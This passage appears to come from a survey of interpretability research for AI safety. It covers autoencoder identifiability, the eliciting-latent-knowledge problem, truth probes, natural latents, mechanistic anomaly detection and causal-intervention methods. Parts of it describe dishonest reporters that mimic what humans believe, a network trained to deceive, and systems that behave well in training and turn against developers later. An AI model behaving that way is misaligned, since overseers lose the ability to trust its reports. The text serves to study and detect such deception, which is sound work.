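They tested the method on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, using sets of pairs with known differences. The score is the correlation between the learned coordinates and the concept labels under the best matching, with 1 being perfect. The method scored 0.91 on pairs of English and French words, against 0.86 for a publicly available autoencoder without a guarantee. The gap was largest, 0.90 against 0.58, on word pairs that went from English to either French or German. The advantage shrank on harder material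 such as refusal, where the scores were 0.62 and 0.61, while a probe trained on the labels reached 0.90. On the much smaller model Pythia-70M, the sparse shift autoencoder scored 0.43 for sycophancy, below all four ordinary autoencoders tested.

These scores measure recovery of concepts that people had labelled, which is stronger evidence than agreement between runs but does not show that the model uses the concepts. A steering test comes closer to showing that. Adding the method's gender direction to Gemma's last layer changed the pronouns in its text from male to female, and this took less strength than with the ordinary autoencoder's direction. A direction for French learned from words for people and their occupations also worked on words for household objects, where ordinary autoencoders did no better than simple baselines.

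In the researchers' experiments, better identification usually went with better steering. But when they gave the encoder more coordinates than there were varying concepts, steering became more accurate even though the match with the labels fell substantially. This complicates the case for uniqueness, because steering could evidently improve without better identification.

### Concepts that always change together

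The uniqueness proof also requires variety in the pairs. For every concept, each of the others must change in some pairs where that concept stays the same. Data in which sentiment and topic always change together, as in the position paper's example, do not meet this requirement.

The budget then does not separate the two concepts. If both change in every pair, by amounts that vary freely, each true list has two non-zero entries. The sum and difference of the two amounts are also non-zero in almost every pair, so listing those instead takes no more non-zero entries. The same is true of nearly every other blend. Training may return any of these blends, and different runs may return different ones. The data determine only the plane that contains the two concepts. A single blend is unique only if the two amounts keep a fixed ratio, in which case the pairs contain just one direction of change.

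It is not enough for only one of the concepts to change without the other. Suppose topic sometimes changes alone, but sentiment never changes without topic. A coordinate that adds some sentiment to topic is then non-zero in exactly the same pairs as topic, so the budget cannot exclude it. If the encoder uses that coordinate, the decoder has to compensate, so its direction for sentiment will also shift topic.

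For safety work, the difficult cases are concepts that people want to distinguish but that rarely occur separately in text, such as a statement being false and the speaker believing it to be false. More data of the same kind would not help. The researchers describe the concepts in the English, French and German pairs as correlated, but the pairs do not test this problem because each contains only one of the two changes.

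### What a sparse autoencoder optimises

Most interpretability researchers use ordinary sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which need no pairs. An SAE takes an activation vector h, computes a long list of feature strengths z, most of them zero, and rebuilds the activations from the list:

z = σ(W₁h + b₁), ĥ = W₂z + b₂.

Here W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are learned weights, and σ is a function that sets most entries to zero. The columns of W₂ are the features, each a direction in activation space. Training minimises

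‖h − ĥ‖² + αR(z),

where R(z) penalises lists with too much activity and α sets the weight of the penalty. Older SAEs use the sum of the entries as the penalty. The popular TopK version has no need of one, because σ keeps only the k largest entries.

This objective rewards accurate reconstruction from few features. It has no term for how the network later uses the activations, and no assumption that would make the solution unique. There are usually many more features than coordinates, so several combinations of features can produce the same activations. For example, if a dictionary in two dimensions contains the directions east, north and north-east, the activation (1, 1) is both "east plus north" and "north-east times √2", and an SAE with k = 2 may use either. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research for AI safety, lists instability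 across seeds and doubts about identifiability among the known problems of SAEs.

### How far training runs agree

Statistical identifiability, or agreement between training runs, is easy to check for SAEs because doing so doesn't require knowing the true features. Disagreement between runs is much stronger evidence against the idea that an SAE finds the one correct list of features than agreement is for it. For example, principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, returns the same directions every time, whether or not the network uses them.

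Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random seed. Each SAE had about 32,000 features. They paired the features one to one to maximize average similarity, first comparing the weights that detect each feature and then the direction it contributes to the SAE's output. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7 (an angle of about 45 degrees or less). By this measure, 42% of the features were shared. For an SAE with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, a larger model, the figure was 30%.

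Even among nine SAEs trained with different seeds, about 35% of an SAE's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these features looked meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted well when it would be active, yet its closest match in another SAE had almost nothing in common with it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE offers one useful way of dividing up the activations, not a complete list of what the model uses, though their evidence concerns only agreement between runs.

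Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked at which features fail to reappear. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features each on a middle layer of GPT-2. They counted a feature as stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs contained a similar direction, and as unstable if at most 5% did. About 52% were stable and 10% unstable. These percentages are not comparable with the earlier, less favorable result, because this test ignored the weights that detect a feature and allowed several features to share a partner. Even training on ten billion tokens reduced the unstable share only to about 8%.

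The unstable features also mattered less. They were active less than half as often as stable ones and tended to respond to word fragments and punctuation. The researchers removed features from the SAE's reconstruction and fed the result back into GPT-2. Removing stable features harmed its predictions considerably more than removing four times as many unstable ones. This intervention on the network gives some evidence about whether GPT-2 uses the features, as well as about agreement. It shows that stable features together carry information that GPT-2's predictions depend on, though GPT-2 might divide that information up differently.

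A control experiment gives another reason to take stability seriously. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared, but automatically written descriptions of the features could still score well. Stability therefore showed whether the activations had any learned structure, which the description scores missed.

### Unstable features in a stable subspace

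Individual features can vary between runs even if the space they occupy stays the same. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of one SAE lie mostly in a limited set of dimensions, which closely matches the set from other seeds. Similarly, in the sentiment and topic example, the data determine the plane but not the two directions within it.

To check whether this could explain the instability, the paper used artificial activations in 32 dimensions, built from 100 known features. Eighty pointed in general directions and twenty lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the eighty almost perfectly with every seed, but each direction they learned for the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the other runs. Because the true features are known, the test measures recovery as well as agreement between runs, and both failed for the features in the plane.

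For GPT-2 the true features are unknown, and Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable feature arises in this way. The shared subspace is also large, with an effective dimension of about 60% of the layer's width, so identifying it reveals little about what any one feature means. Still, the result weakens a common argument against SAEs. If a network stores something in a plane, two SAEs can describe that plane correctly using different features, and the mismatch shows only that individual features were the wrong thing to compare.

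### Making the features reproducible

SAE training can also be changed so that runs agree more often. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, treat statistical identifiability of SAEs as a prerequisite for finding a network's true concepts. They require independent runs to produce nearly the same features and nearly the same feature strengths for each input, apart from order and sign.

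The east and north example shows why they ask for both. Two SAEs might learn the same three directions and still describe the activation (1, 1) differently. Nelson and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the features are perfectly stable, but that the descriptions nearly match under certain conditions. The most important condition is that the features active in any two inputs, taken together, are close to perpendicular, which east, north and north-east are not. The inputs must also combine the features in sufficiently varied ways, and the reconstruction error must be small. The upper bound on the difference between runs shrinks to zero as that error does.

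They then changed the standard TopK SAE in three steps. First, they allowed negative feature strengths, so that one feature can represent both a concept and its opposite. Second, they added a penalty that pushes features that are active together towards right angles with each other. Third, they added an encoder that refines its output over five rounds. The table compares pairs of runs after each step. "Direction" is the average cosine similarity of matched features, and "overlap" is the number of features active in both runs for the same input, divided by the number active in either.

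| Version | Artificial data: direction | Artificial data: overlap | Pythia-160M: direction | Pythia-160M: overlap | Pythia-160M: reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.166 |
| With negative strengths | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.177 |
| With right-angle penalty added | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.179 |
| With five-round encoder added | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.148 |

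On artificial data built from 4,096 random directions, the full method made runs agree almost perfectly. On Pythia, a real language model, runs agreed slightly less than with the standard SAE on both measures, and the first change alone worked best. This is consistent with the theory, because the guarantee means little when reconstruction error is far from zero, and the error on Pythia was about 150 times the 0.001 measured on the artificial data. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training fails to find the best solution. Another possible explanation is that real activations are not sparse combinations of a fixed list of directions, in which case there is no unique list for a better method to find.

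The versions whose runs agreed more were not consistently more useful either. The researchers ran four standard tests on the Pythia SAEs. One measured how little the reconstruction disturbs the language model, one measured how well single features match concepts that people specified in advance, and two measured how selective the effects of removing a feature are. The version whose runs agreed most came last in three of the tests. The version whose runs agreed least disturbed the language model least and narrowly did best on one of the two removal tests. Most of the differences were small, and the comparison involved only one small model.

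## Translating a model's knowledge into human terms

Even if every training run reproduces the same features, up to order and scale, those features have no labels. Someone has to work out which ones stand for "diamond" or "theft" before a supervisor can use them. The strongest safety argument for a unique readout in human terms concerns this step. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the problem of extracting what a model has learned about the world, including facts that people cannot check.

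### The diamond and the two reporters

In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part of it, the predictor, uses the camera's recent footage and a proposed sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage people would approve of. Many sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might let a thief replace the diamond with a fake, or put a picture of it in front of the camera, and the predicted footage would still look perfect.

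To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must take the fake or the picture into account. In this sense it knows that the diamond is gone. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a reporter, a readout that uses the predictor's activations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" People would train the reporter on cases where they are sure of the answer.

At least two reporters would do well in this training. The direct translator converts the predictor's model of the world into human concepts. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator searches those points for the diamond and checks whether it is inside the vault. The human simulator uses only the footage and the actions to infer what a person who saw them would believe.

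| What happens | What people see | Direct translator | Human simulator | Training label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | A diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it openly | An empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A thief covers the camera clumsily | A diamond with the edge of a photograph | No | No | No |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | A diamond | No | Yes | None that is reliable |

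The two reporters differ only in the last row, where people have no correct label to train on. If the other labels are correct, both reporters have the same training loss, so training on checkable cases cannot select the honest one, the direct translator. But if fakes fool the labellers in 10 of 1,000 cases, the direct translator disagrees with 10 labels and the human simulator with none, so training favours the simulator.

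Given this evidence, both reporters belong to the same equivalence class. But unlike the two formulations of classical mechanics, they disagree in the case where the diamond's owner most needs an answer.

### Attempts to favour the honest reporter

Better labels help only up to a point. A person could operate the vault, tamper with the camera in a way that would fool an observer, and then label the case truthfully. A reporter that imitates an ordinary observer would get such cases wrong. But a reporter could instead imitate the best reasoning possible with human concepts and check for every software weakness a person might exploit. It would miss only attacks that depend on something people don't understand, such as an unfamiliar physical effect that corrupts a computer's memory. AI assistants could teach people more, but Christiano and colleagues argue that training a network may discover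 knowledge much more efficiently than anyone could explain it.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes varying the quality of oversight during training and telling the model how good it is, in the hope that the model will later answer as it would to an ideal evaluator. The ambiguity remains, because the model could extrapolate to an exceptionally careful human observer and still not report the truth.

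Developers could also choose a reporter based on how it works. The human simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning, so a penalty for complexity might exclude it. But if the predictor is very large and represents the world as atoms or fields, translating its knowledge could be more complex than simulating a human. A penalty for computing time has a similar problem, although Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about it.

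They also consider penalising reporters that use the last stages of the predictor's computation, since the predictor presumably computes what happens to the diamond before it computes the footage. But suppose a robber first disables the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is disabled, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, though its fate is still undecided. A reporter that answers "safe" at that point finishes before the honest one.

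The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the original problem, discusses another idea in *ELK prize results*. The idea is to reward reporters whose answers vary more, because the human simulator gives the same answer for a real diamond and a perfect fake. But a dishonest reporter could get this reward by using the predictor's activations as a source of random numbers to pick among the stories that fit the footage.

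These counterexamples show what training could produce but give little evidence of how often it would. Christiano and colleagues want a method that works in the worst case, though they find it plausible at first sight that a reporter trained on easy questions would learn to translate, since the predictor has already done most of the computation. An engineer might accept that argument for a low-stakes system. A high-stakes system would need evidence for it, and high accuracy on cases with known answers would not provide any, because both reporters would achieve that accuracy.

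### Looking for truth without labels

Truth obeys logical rules that hold even when people don't know the answers. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to use these rules to find truth in a language model's activations without any labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It removes the average difference between the "yes" texts and the "no" texts from the activations, and then trains a linear probe p to give each text a probability of being true. For a pair x⁺ and x⁻, the loss is

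[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to one, and the second penalises indecision. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. Burns and colleagues argued that few features other than truth would satisfy these requirements. Across ten datasets, the method was more accurate than asking the model directly.

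Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no property of the questions satisfies the CCS conditions equally well. One such property is having an even number of words. "Are cats mammals?" has three words, so a probe for this property gives the "yes" text 0 and the "no" text 1. For a question with four words, it gives 1 and 0. The probabilities always add up to one and are never indecisive, so the loss is zero, even though the probe doesn't depend on whether cats are mammals. They also proved that any CCS probe can be changed to give any set of answers without changing a symmetrical version of the loss.

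The proof allows any function as a probe, but a linear probe may not be able to count words, and training might still happen to find truth. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, several of them on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They asked whether film reviews were positive and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. CCS's accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%). Many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, identified the added word perfectly. Two standard methods that ignore logical consistency, principal component analysis and clustering, also mostly found the word.

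Random words are an artificial distraction, so another experiment added the opinion of a character called Alice, again chosen at random. The methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a third experiment, the prompt only explained that Alice dislikes capitalism and gives wrong answers about companies. Almost half of the CCS probes gave her wrong answers on that topic, while the other methods mostly remained accurate. An ordinary probe trained with labels worked well throughout, so the correct answers were present in the activations, but the consistency requirement did not single them out.

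Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods to have the same problem as CCS. A language model predicts internet text better if it represents what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each set of beliefs can be logically consistent. Adding more rules of logic would therefore not separate the model's own knowledge from its representation of someone else's beliefs. The experiments only partly support this explanation. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probe in the Alice experiment may have detected only whether the word "positive" in her opinion matched the word at the end of the text.

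### Later tests of truth probes

Newer methods have the same weakness. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested methods without labels alongside methods that train on easy questions and hope for the best on hard ones, as in the diamond example. They used two versions of Llama 3.1, a model family from 2024, and data with three difficulties that earlier tests had mostly avoided:

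- Some feature was more prominent than truth. On a set of political statements, most methods sorted the statements by political leaning even when the prompt asked whether they were accurate.
- The training examples were unbalanced. To learn to recognise malicious computer commands, for instance, a method might receive examples of which 99% or even all were safe.
- Some questions had no definite answer. The researchers mixed mathematics problems with political value judgements, which should have received middling scores.

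Every existing method did significantly worse on these datasets than on datasets without the difficulties, and none was reliable on any of them. Combining several probes or the two kinds of method helped only partly. Current models may represent truth more prominently than Llama 3.1 does, but this is hard to check without the correct answers.

Labels do not solve the problem either if they come from the wrong situations. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) studies a network that learned from rewards to deceive in some contexts. A truth probe failed in the deceptive contexts when it was fitted only on contexts where the network complied, but a probe fitted on both kinds recovered the true answer perfectly from the same activations. When a network answers truthfully, the true answer is also the one it is about to output, so a probe fitted only on truthful answers might track either one. Examples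 of deception with known answers separate the two, but in the case of the perfect fake, nobody can label such examples.

### When concepts must match

Direct translation is possible only if the predictor's model determines the human concept. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions that guarantee this. In its setup, two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains the connection between the parts with a latent variable, which neither agent observes directly. Bob's latent may be completely different from Alice's, but each latent must satisfy mediation, meaning that X₁ and X₂ are independent once its value is known.

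Alice's latent is natural if it also satisfies redundancy, meaning that X₁ and X₂ each determine its value on their own. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be sure her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

For example, suppose a coin lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time, and X₁ and X₂ are two batches of 1,000 flips. Alice's latent is the type of coin. Once she knows the type, the first batch gives no further information about the second, so mediation holds. The majority result in either batch reveals the type with less than a one-in-a-billion chance of error, so redundancy holds almost exactly. Bob might use a strange latent, such as the complete record of the first batch. It satisfies mediation too, and he can work out the type of coin from it.

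If each batch is a single flip, the guarantee no longer holds. Bob can still use the result of the first flip as his latent, but he can guess the type correctly from it only 60% of the time.

The coin example illustrates both halves of the proof. Any information that X₁ and X₂ share has to pass through Bob's latent, because otherwise they would still be dependent once its value was known. A redundant latent consists entirely of shared information, so Bob's latent determines it. Conversely, Bob can always choose X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, so Alice has a guarantee only if each of them determines hers. The result also holds approximately when there are small errors. If mediation fails by ε₁ bits and redundancy by ε₂ bits, Bob's latent leaves at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Alice's.

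If Alice is a human supervisor and Bob is an AI system, the theorem gives conditions under which a direct translator exists for one of her concepts. Temperature, for example, meets these conditions because distant parts of a gas at equilibrium all indicate the same temperature and are otherwise nearly independent. But many pairs of observations have no natural latent. The assumption that the two agents make the same predictions is also harder to justify when the AI system predicts better than people do, although it needs to hold only for X₁ and X₂.

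In the diamond example, whether a concept is natural depends on the choice of observations. Let X₁ and X₂ be pictures from two cameras. If a thief can leave a perfect fake, neither picture determines whether the real diamond is in the vault, so the concept "the real diamond is in the vault" fails the redundancy condition. "Something that looks like a diamond is on the pedestal" may pass, but that is what the human simulator reports. To make the real diamond natural, Alice would need observations that each expose a fake, such as two separate chemical tests. Even then, the theorem proves only that a translation exists. Wentworth and Lorell note that the agents still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

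### Evidence that representations converge

Whether real minds share concepts is partly an empirical question. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which they couldn't do unless they already divided up the world much as their parents do. The best-known claim about neural networks is the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024: as models become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if they learn from different kinds of data.

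According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), Huh and colleagues tested this by measuring whether models place the same items close together. One way is to take a set of captioned photographs, find each photograph's nearest neighbours in an image model and each caption's nearest neighbours in a language model, and count how many neighbours each photograph shares with its caption. Better models tended to agree more.

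Part of this trend came from how similarity was measured. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that wider and deeper networks get higher similarity scores even when their representations don't match more closely. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best score. Two models with 24 layers each allow 576 comparisons, and two with 48 layers allow 2,304, so the deeper models have more chances to score high by luck. Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the items to see what scores chance would produce.

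After the correction, most of the convergence in measures of overall structure disappeared. Networks still matched on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a more modest "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods.

Their negative result is disputed. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) showed that correcting the best score over many layers can by itself remove the growth in overall similarity, so global convergence remains an open question. The paper also ranks kinds of agreement from weak to strong. The Platonic hypothesis claims one of the strongest, but the evidence for it, overlap between neighbours, concerns one of the weakest.

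The evidence is also limited for the diamond case because most tests use networks that process text or still images. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that researchers have hardly studied convergence in models that, like the vault's predictor, predict the effects of actions.

Even strong convergence would not settle what the shared structure means. Two image models might both place huskies near wolves because the animals look alike or because both appear in snow. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues more generally that, without a stronger test of what a representation is about, convergence may reflect spurious correlations. Convergence also does not determine whether a reporter translates honestly or simulates a human, since even a predictor with perfectly human concepts could feed a human simulator. It does make honest translation more likely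 to be simple, which would help a complexity penalty select it.

### Concepts without human words

A model may also rely on concepts that people lack. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI system that makes long-term social forecasts from principles that don't involve what individual people want or believe. They worry more about messy cases, in which a network's internal structure doesn't correspond to anything people would recognise as an abstraction. They also warn that the best predictive model might have no component for "diamond" or "robber".

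This is a serious objection to translating everything, but their proposal requires only correct answers to plain questions about the world, such as whether the diamond is in the room. The answer may be a complicated function of thousands of alien quantities, but the supervisor needs only the result. Similarly, Wentworth and Lorell's theorem can guarantee that a human concept is a function of the machine's concepts, but not that each of the machine's concepts is a function of human ones.

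True answers to plain questions can still leave out a danger. A plan might keep the diamond in place but cause harm that people have no concept of, so nobody would think to ask about it. The stranger the model's concepts are, the harder it is to find the correct function and to recognise it. Christiano and colleagues hope that the right correspondence would be obvious when people saw it, but they do not regard that hope as a solution.

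### Detecting an unusual reason

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes a way to avoid most of the translation. People first collect cases in which the diamond stays on camera and they are confident that it stayed in the vault. Researchers then use the predictor's weights to explain why it predicts that the diamond will stay on camera. The explanation might be that the cameras receive light reflected from a stable arrangement of atoms. For each new plan, a detector checks whether that explanation still accounts for the prediction.

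If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the pictures don't change, but the usual explanation for that, a stable arrangement of atoms, no longer holds. The detector therefore raises an alarm. Nobody needs to know how the theft worked or have words for the predictor's concepts.

Let f(x) be some feature of the model's output on input x, such as how safe the diamond appears. The trusted cases have an average value E[f], and the explanation accounts for how f varies around it. For a new input x*, the method checks how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] the same explanation accounts for. Unlike an ordinary anomaly detector, which flags unusual inputs, this method flags unusual processing, which can occur even on an ordinary-looking input. ARC hopes it would also catch a system that behaves well in training and turns against its developers later.

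The proposal largely avoids having to translate the model's knowledge into human terms, but it still faces a form of the uniqueness problem. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) observes that the detector depends mainly on dividing the network correctly into mechanisms, and less on describing them. Sparse autoencoders identify active features, but the mechanisms are in the network's parameters. The choice of how to divide the network still matters if one division makes a theft look like a new mechanism and another makes it look like a familiar one.

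The method can also fail if the trusted cases include an undetected theft, because theft may then become part of the normal explanation. Harmless changes are a problem too, because a diamond protected by a new lock stays in place for a new reason. A strict detector would raise an alarm for the lock, but making it more lenient might cause it to miss the fake.

Early experiments have had mixed results. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tried many detectors on language models deliberately given odd behaviours. Some detectors worked very well on particular tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. They concluded that such detectors might suit low-stakes uses but need to improve before high-stakes use. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) instead uses influence functions, which estimate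 how far two inputs depend on the same parameters. This offers a practical way to measure whether a new input uses familiar mechanisms, but it also needs a trusted set of normal examples.

The theory is less advanced than the experiments. In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Mike Winer writes that nobody has yet turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that ARC has mostly set it aside while it works on explaining why models perform well. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano, now ARC's executive director, similarly writes that the main bottleneck will probably be finding explanations at all. He thinks explaining a network's behaviour is more likely than not to be much harder than training the network to produce it.

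## How causal interventions test a representation

Researchers can use interventions to test an explanation of a network even when nobody can check whether the network's answers are correct. The most systematic tests start with a simple algorithm that might describe what the network does.

Suppose a network receives four objects, a, b, c and d, and learns to compute

y = ((a==b) == (c==d)),

where "==" gives true if two things are the same and false otherwise. The answer is true if both pairs match or neither does. An obvious algorithm compares a with b, compares c with d, and then compares the two results. To find out whether the network works this way, researchers pick some activations that might store the result of a==b, and make an interchange intervention:

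1. They run the network on a base input with a=b and c≠d. The two comparisons disagree, so the output is false.
2. They run it on a source input with a≠b, and record the chosen activations.
3. They run the base input again, but replace the chosen activations with the recorded ones.
4. They make the same swap in the algorithm. Now a==b is false and c==d is still false, so the comparisons agree and the algorithm outputs true.

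The swap counts as a match if the network also outputs true. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps that match, so 92 matches in 100 swaps give an IIA of 0.92.

That number should be compared with the score for swapping irrelevant activations. When the source and the base have the same value of a==b, the algorithm predicts no change, so swapping irrelevant activations also produces a match. If this is true of half the swaps, irrelevant activations score 0.5, and an IIA of 0.92 means that at least 84% of the swaps that should have changed the output did so.

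Ideally, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that the two respond alike to matching interventions. If we change the network and then translate its state into the algorithm's terms, we get the same result as if we had translated the change first and made it in the algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) develops this into a general theory of when an algorithm is a faithful simplification of a network. Trained networks rarely meet this ideal exactly, and IIA measures how close they come.

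Interventions can distinguish between explanations that fit the same behaviour. Another algorithm for the same task could store only the identity of a and do all the comparing in its last step. It would give the same output as the first algorithm for every input, but it would respond differently to swaps.

### Distributed alignment search

A swap can fail because the algorithm is wrong or because the researchers chose the wrong activations. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the second problem with a tiny network that computes "x₁ and x₂" from inputs of 0 or 1. Its two neurons are

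h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂,

and it outputs true if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8. Take the base input (0, 1) and the source (1, 1). If h₁ stored x₁, swapping it would make the output true. In fact the swap gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is too low. But the neurons hold the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees. If we undo the rotation, swap the first coordinate and rotate back, the sum is 1.88 and the output is true.

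Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation and uses it as the alignment map, the function that matches activations to the algorithm's variables. Researchers choose a layer and decide how many rotated coordinates to assign to each variable. Each training example consists of a base input, one or more source inputs, and the output that the algorithm predicts after the swap. DAS rotates the activations of all the inputs, copies the assigned coordinates from source to base, rotates back, and lets the network finish its computation. The cross-entropy loss for each example is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the algorithm's predicted output. The loss is 0.11 when p is 0.9 and 0.69 when p is 0.5.

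Training changes only the rotation, while the network and the algorithm stay fixed. Restricting the map to rotations is essential because, as Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, an unrestricted map can fit any network to any algorithm under mild assumptions.

Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to a network with three layers of 16 neurons that had learned the four-object task. The table shows the IIA for different proposals about what the network stores, when each variable is assigned eight rotated coordinates.

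| Proposed content | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results of both comparisons | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Result of a==b only | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Identity of a | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

The first layer fits the obvious algorithm perfectly. A search over groups of neurons, without rotation, reached only 0.60 there. These figures are the best of three runs and were measured on the swaps used in training, so they are somewhat generous. Later work, such as *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025), scores the rotation on held-out swaps. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extended DAS to also learn the number of coordinates and applied it to the language model Alpaca.

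Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on untrained networks that performed the task at chance. IIA did not rise above chance in small networks, but it did when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the input, because DAS then had more random structure to search. A high IIA in a wide network is therefore more convincing if an untrained network of the same size scores much lower.

A description of what a network stores can be wrong even when its IIA is perfect. In another experiment, the language model BERT had to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". The proposed variable was whether the first word implies the second, and DAS found coordinates for it in layer 9 with an IIA of 1.00. Geiger and colleagues then applied a second rotation to those coordinates and found that they split almost perfectly into the identities of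 the two words (IIA 0.98 for one of them). Swapping both words also swaps the relation between them, so the original test would give the same result whether BERT stored the relation or the pair of words. For the four-object network, the same follow-up gave an IIA of 0.51, so that network seemed to store the comparison itself.

### Causal scrubbing

An interchange intervention tests the parts of a network that the proposed algorithm uses, so it can miss important parts that the algorithm leaves out. *Causal Scrubbing*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a method that also tests for such omissions. Researchers write their hypothesis as a diagram that matches some parts of the network to steps of an algorithm. They then replace as many activations as the hypothesis allows, all at once, and measure how well the network still performs.

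In Redwood Research's example, a network receives three numbers. The hypothesis is that part A computes whether the first number exceeds 3, part B computes whether the second does, and part D computes whether at least one of them does, while the third number and part C are irrelevant. On the input (5, 6, 7), the researchers can then replace A's activation with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because both inputs start with a number above 3. B's activation can't come from (8, 0, 4), since 0 is below 3, but it can come from (1, 9, 2). C's activation can come from any input. The procedure works backwards from the output and repeats these replacements at every step. If the network actually relies on the third number or on C, its performance falls.

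Replacing C's activation with one from another input keeps C's usual value and removes only its connection to the current input. Setting C to zero would be a simpler way to show that it is irrelevant, but this could disrupt the network even if C carries no information about the input. For example, C might always output about 5, and later layers might have adapted to that value.

Redwood Research acknowledges that the method cannot rule out every incorrect hypothesis, because it tests only which inputs a part treats as equivalent. If A passes the first number on and D checks whether it exceeds 3, replacing a 5 with an 8 would still leave the output unchanged. The hypothesis would pass even though it puts the comparison in the wrong place. The same problem arose with BERT's pair of words.

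### Othello-GPT

The best-known intervention test of a world model uses the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black or white discs on a board of 64 squares. A legal move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the colours of discs all over the board.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data contained lists of moves such as "C5, D6", but not the board or the rules. The model's top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time. Memorisation can't explain this, because a version trained without any games that open with C5, a quarter of all possible games, still made illegal predictions 0.02% of the time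 on unseen games.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on more than 20% of squares, not much better than they did on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer were wrong on 1.7% of squares at the trained network's best layer, compared with about 26% for the untrained network.

To test whether the network used this information, they chose one disc to flip and adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the probe's output matched the new board. A single edit was not enough because the next layer partly restored the original disc from information the edit had not reached, so they repeated the edit at each later layer. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg compare the layers to scratch paper on which the network builds and uses its world model at the same time, so controlling the model may require changes in several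 places.

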